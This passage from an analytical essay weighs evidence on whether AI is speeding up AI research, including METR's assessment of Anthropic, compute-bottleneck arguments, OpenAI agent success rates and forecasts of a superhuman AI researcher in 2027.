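capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but any improvement beyond 100 adds nothing. A million AI researchers could keep finding better algorithms without making their models any better until the company got more chips.

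In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), Davidson accepts that scale dependence makes an explosion less likely but argues that the effect is small. He thinks AI companies measure their progress every few months, so training compute has little time to grow between when an algorithm is discovered and when its benefit is measured.

He illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. With its old algorithms, it would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so its efficiency seems to have improved 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of extra compute, the company can use the new algorithms to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain on fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

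On a logarithmic scale, that correction reduces the measured progress, and therefore r, by about a quarter. It would lower Davidson and Houlden's median from 1.2 to 0.9 and Tadepalli's efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.8. The real correction might be smaller, but the central estimates are so close to 1 that even a modest correction could bring an estimate below 1.

Davidson's reply also applies better to companies' private measurements than to the published estimates. Several published estimates cover a decade or more in which training compute grew enormously, so scale dependence could have inflated them much more than it would inflate a comparison between two recent models. Davidson asks companies to publish how well new algorithms perform at the previous year's scale, which would let others calculate r for fixed compute.

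Scale dependence also worsens the shortage of experiment compute, as James Tillman and Davidson discuss in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Automated researchers with little compute for experiments would have trouble recognising an idea that helps only in large training runs. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a mixture-of-experts design is only 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A researcher with only enough compute for the smaller test might discard it. Better methods of extrapolating from small runs would help, and automated researchers could work on those too.

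But past algorithms may favour large scale because researchers were looking for ones that did. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies expected their compute to keep growing, so they had little reason to search for methods that worked best on a fixed amount. AI researchers who knew they would get no more chips could search for those methods instead, as university laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. We can't tell from the history of leading models how many such methods exist, because the models' developers have never had to work for long without more compute.

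## Whether progress has already sped up without faster compute growth

In November 2026, METR published evidence from Anthropic that is hard to reconcile with the strictest view of compute bottlenecks. On that view, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips, so AI could do much of a company's research without speeding up the company's progress.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

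METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

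The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration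 over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers can judge the index figures for themselves, but METR's reasons for the 80 percent are missing. METR is a nonprofit that accepts no payment for its assessments (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

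The index figures also depend on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the 1.9 comes from faulty measurement. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make 1.4 the less reliable figure.

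It is also hard to tell a lasting acceleration from a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic placed that model about 5.8 points above the earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the trend. Scores from unreleased models make a single jump less plausible, and they raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

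The acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 came before AI did much of the research. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the new acceleration is in addition to the earlier one. But the earlier one is a reason for caution about the 80 percent figure, because a new training method can nearly double the pace of progress by itself.

METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which Narayanan expects people to hand over to AI first. Models also score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure, even in public models.

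Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August the company published a document saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

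### Small training runs and large research budgets

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than about a ninth of the estimated training compute for GPT-6 Astra. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high.

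These figures weaken the argument that better models require ever larger training runs, but they have less bearing on whether research requires a lot of compute. About 32,000 H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, could do 10²⁶ operations in three months. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million such chips at the end of 2025. A leading company that does training runs of this size can therefore keep most of its chips for experiments and customers. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

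### How much research AI agents can complete

Few companies publish data on what AI does in their research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents at the company finished research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these results:

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
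|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones seven months earlier. If the shorter tasks were typically three hours long and the longer ones six, METR's time-horizon curve implies that the task length at which agents succeed half the time rose from a little under one hour to about 2.4 hours. That is a doubling every five months, slightly slower than the 131 days METR had measured for models since 2023. OpenAI's figures are therefore evidence of fast progress, but not of a new acceleration. The calculation is rough, and the tasks researchers chose to give agents may have changed between March and October.

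The success rate also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. If a project needs both, people still have to do much of the coding, so the whole project speeds up less than the monitoring does.

AI labour uses compute too. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for some researchers. Chips that run these agents can't run experiments at the same time, so a company with fixed compute would have to choose between more agents and more experiments.

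In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of research activity, such as code written and experiments run. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. But OpenAI did have what it called an automated research intern, which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

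### Evidence from outside the companies

*Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026) examines public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models have increased the rate of discovery. It uses discoveries because they are harder to inflate than benchmark scores, which can overstate progress if developers train models on similar tasks. The records help test whether AI speeds up research in general. They can't settle what happened at Anthropic, because the company keeps its most valuable algorithms secret and the records end in August 2026, too early to cover the latest models.

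Revenue also doesn't depend on benchmarks, but it can mislead in a different way. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth would speed up as Anthropic's share of the total rose, even if neither company grew faster than before.

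For example, suppose one company earns $9 billion and triples its revenue each year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold each year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. METR's estimate for Anthropic avoids this problem because it follows a single company.

### How much faster the researchers have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made research labour much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps.

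First, better algorithms are only part of progress, and the rest comes mainly from more training compute. If algorithms used to contribute a fraction s of progress and the contribution of compute hasn't changed, then

software speed-up = (overall speed-up − (1 − s)) / s

*My picture of the present in AI* guesses that s is around 60 to 80 percent. Doubling the overall rate of progress would then require algorithms to improve 2.3 to 2.7 times as fast. Cotra puts this speedup at roughly 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.

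Second, researchers need compute as well as labour to find better algorithms. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that neither sets a ceiling on the pace, so labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, which is a factor of 4 to 9.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so research labour has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10. This is like giving everyone at Anthropic ten days for each day that passes outside, which would help much more than hiring ten times as many people, because the extra people would get in one another's way.

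Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. But people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, so a more cautious estimate uses the amount of code they write. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. This is a lower bound and excludes help with anything other than coding.

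Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Unless the help from AI grew very quickly after that, either this estimate or the later one is badly wrong.

### Why a doubled pace doesn't reveal the ceiling

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's findings count against only the most extreme bottleneck view. They do not test the view he finds more plausible, that bottlenecks would cap progress at several times today's pace.

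The research formula from the previous section makes the difficulty clear. With labour and compute equally important at the start, it gives the following amounts of labour for different speed-ups in software progress:

| Software speed-up | Labour needed if the ceiling is 4 | If the ceiling is 32 | If there is no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.8 times | 4.5 times | 4 times |
| 3 times | 42 times | 12 times | 9 times |
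| 3.9 times | 6,200 times | 25 times | 15 times |

A company with a ceiling of 4 needs only slightly more labour than one with a ceiling of 32 for any gain up to a doubling. The difference becomes enormous just below the lower ceiling, but by METR's estimate Anthropic hasn't reached that point.

Even an exact measurement of labour might not yet show whether there is a ceiling. Suppose AI has made labour 12 times as productive, and algorithms contribute 70 percent of ordinary progress. Leaving aside that ideas get harder to find, overall progress would be 2.0 times as fast with a ceiling of 4, 2.4 times as fast with a ceiling of 32, and 2.7 times as fast with no ceiling. All three fall within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Cotra's estimate of labour can't show whether there is a ceiling either, because it assumes from the start that there is none.

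Anthropic's compute wasn't fixed either. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year, so its researchers had far more chips for experiments by the end of METR's period than at the start. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, which is a weaker finding than progress on constant compute would be. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. Davidson's correction for algorithms that work best at large scale would apply here too, since new methods could still benefit from larger training runs.

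Davidson separates the feedback loop into three links, and thinks the METR report is evidence about each of them:

- More capable AI provides more research labour. He now considers this link much stronger than he did before.
- More labour increases total research effort, even if compute doesn't keep up. He considers this link only slightly stronger.
- More research effort produces more capable AI. He considers this link a bit stronger, because some of the speed-up seems to have come from progress getting easier.

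If AI didn't provide much extra labour, and neither hiring nor experiment compute sped up, the remaining explanation for the faster progress is that research produces larger gains than people thought, which would strengthen the third link. Davidson therefore thinks almost anyone who accepts the speed-up should consider an intelligence explosion more likely, though he adds that it "could still go either way". He made a much larger change to his forecast of when AI will automate AI research.

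### The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, drew a stronger conclusion in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI alone had sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its earlier pace, which is roughly what remains after removing a fifth of the increase from 1 to 1.9. Their estimate put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

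The result contradicted the group's model. Less than three months earlier, its most aggressive forecast, by Daniel Kokotajlo, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group explored several explanations for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

All of its forecasters now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. On these forecasts, AI could go from automating AI research to reaching that level in only months.

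The group used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| The group's model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much each index point helps research | July or December 2027 |
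| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

These methods are less independent than they look because they rely heavily on data from Anthropic, and several use METR's estimate directly. One error could therefore move many of the dates together. The earliest date also depends on an unusual set of model runs. The forecast moved later when the group kept only runs that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

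A surprising measurement can be a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4 percent chance that AI has caused a large speed-up. An assessment would report one 80 percent of the time if it had happened, and 10 percent of the time if it hadn't. After a positive report, the chance that the speed-up is real is

(0.04 × 0.80) / (0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.10) = 25 percent

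These numbers are invented, and METR saw private evidence that might make a false alarm much less likely than 10 percent. But keeping only the model runs that match the report means treating the report as certainly right. Other forecasters had also expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz, who was not surprised by METR's result, says Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

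### A steep acceleration without a jump

A year at 1.9 times the old pace puts a developer about 11 months ahead of its earlier trend. Claude Mythos Preview, the clearest jump in the public data, was about five months ahead of trend. Both are far smaller than the jumps AI Impacts counted as discontinuities, which had to be worth at least ten years of earlier progress.

Progress could pass that mark without a sudden break. If a developer's pace doubled each year for three years, it would make two, four and then eight years of progress at the old pace, ending up 11 years ahead of the old trend.

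In Yudkowsky's chain-reaction comparison, k is the further improvement that each improvement makes possible, and the loop sustains itself once k reaches 1. A 1.7-fold speed-up corresponds roughly to a k of 0.4, compared with the 0.1 to 0.2 implied by Naam's estimate. From 0.4, k would have to rise about two and a half-fold for the loop to sustain itself. If that happened within a year, a company that measured its own progress could see k rising but would have only months to react.
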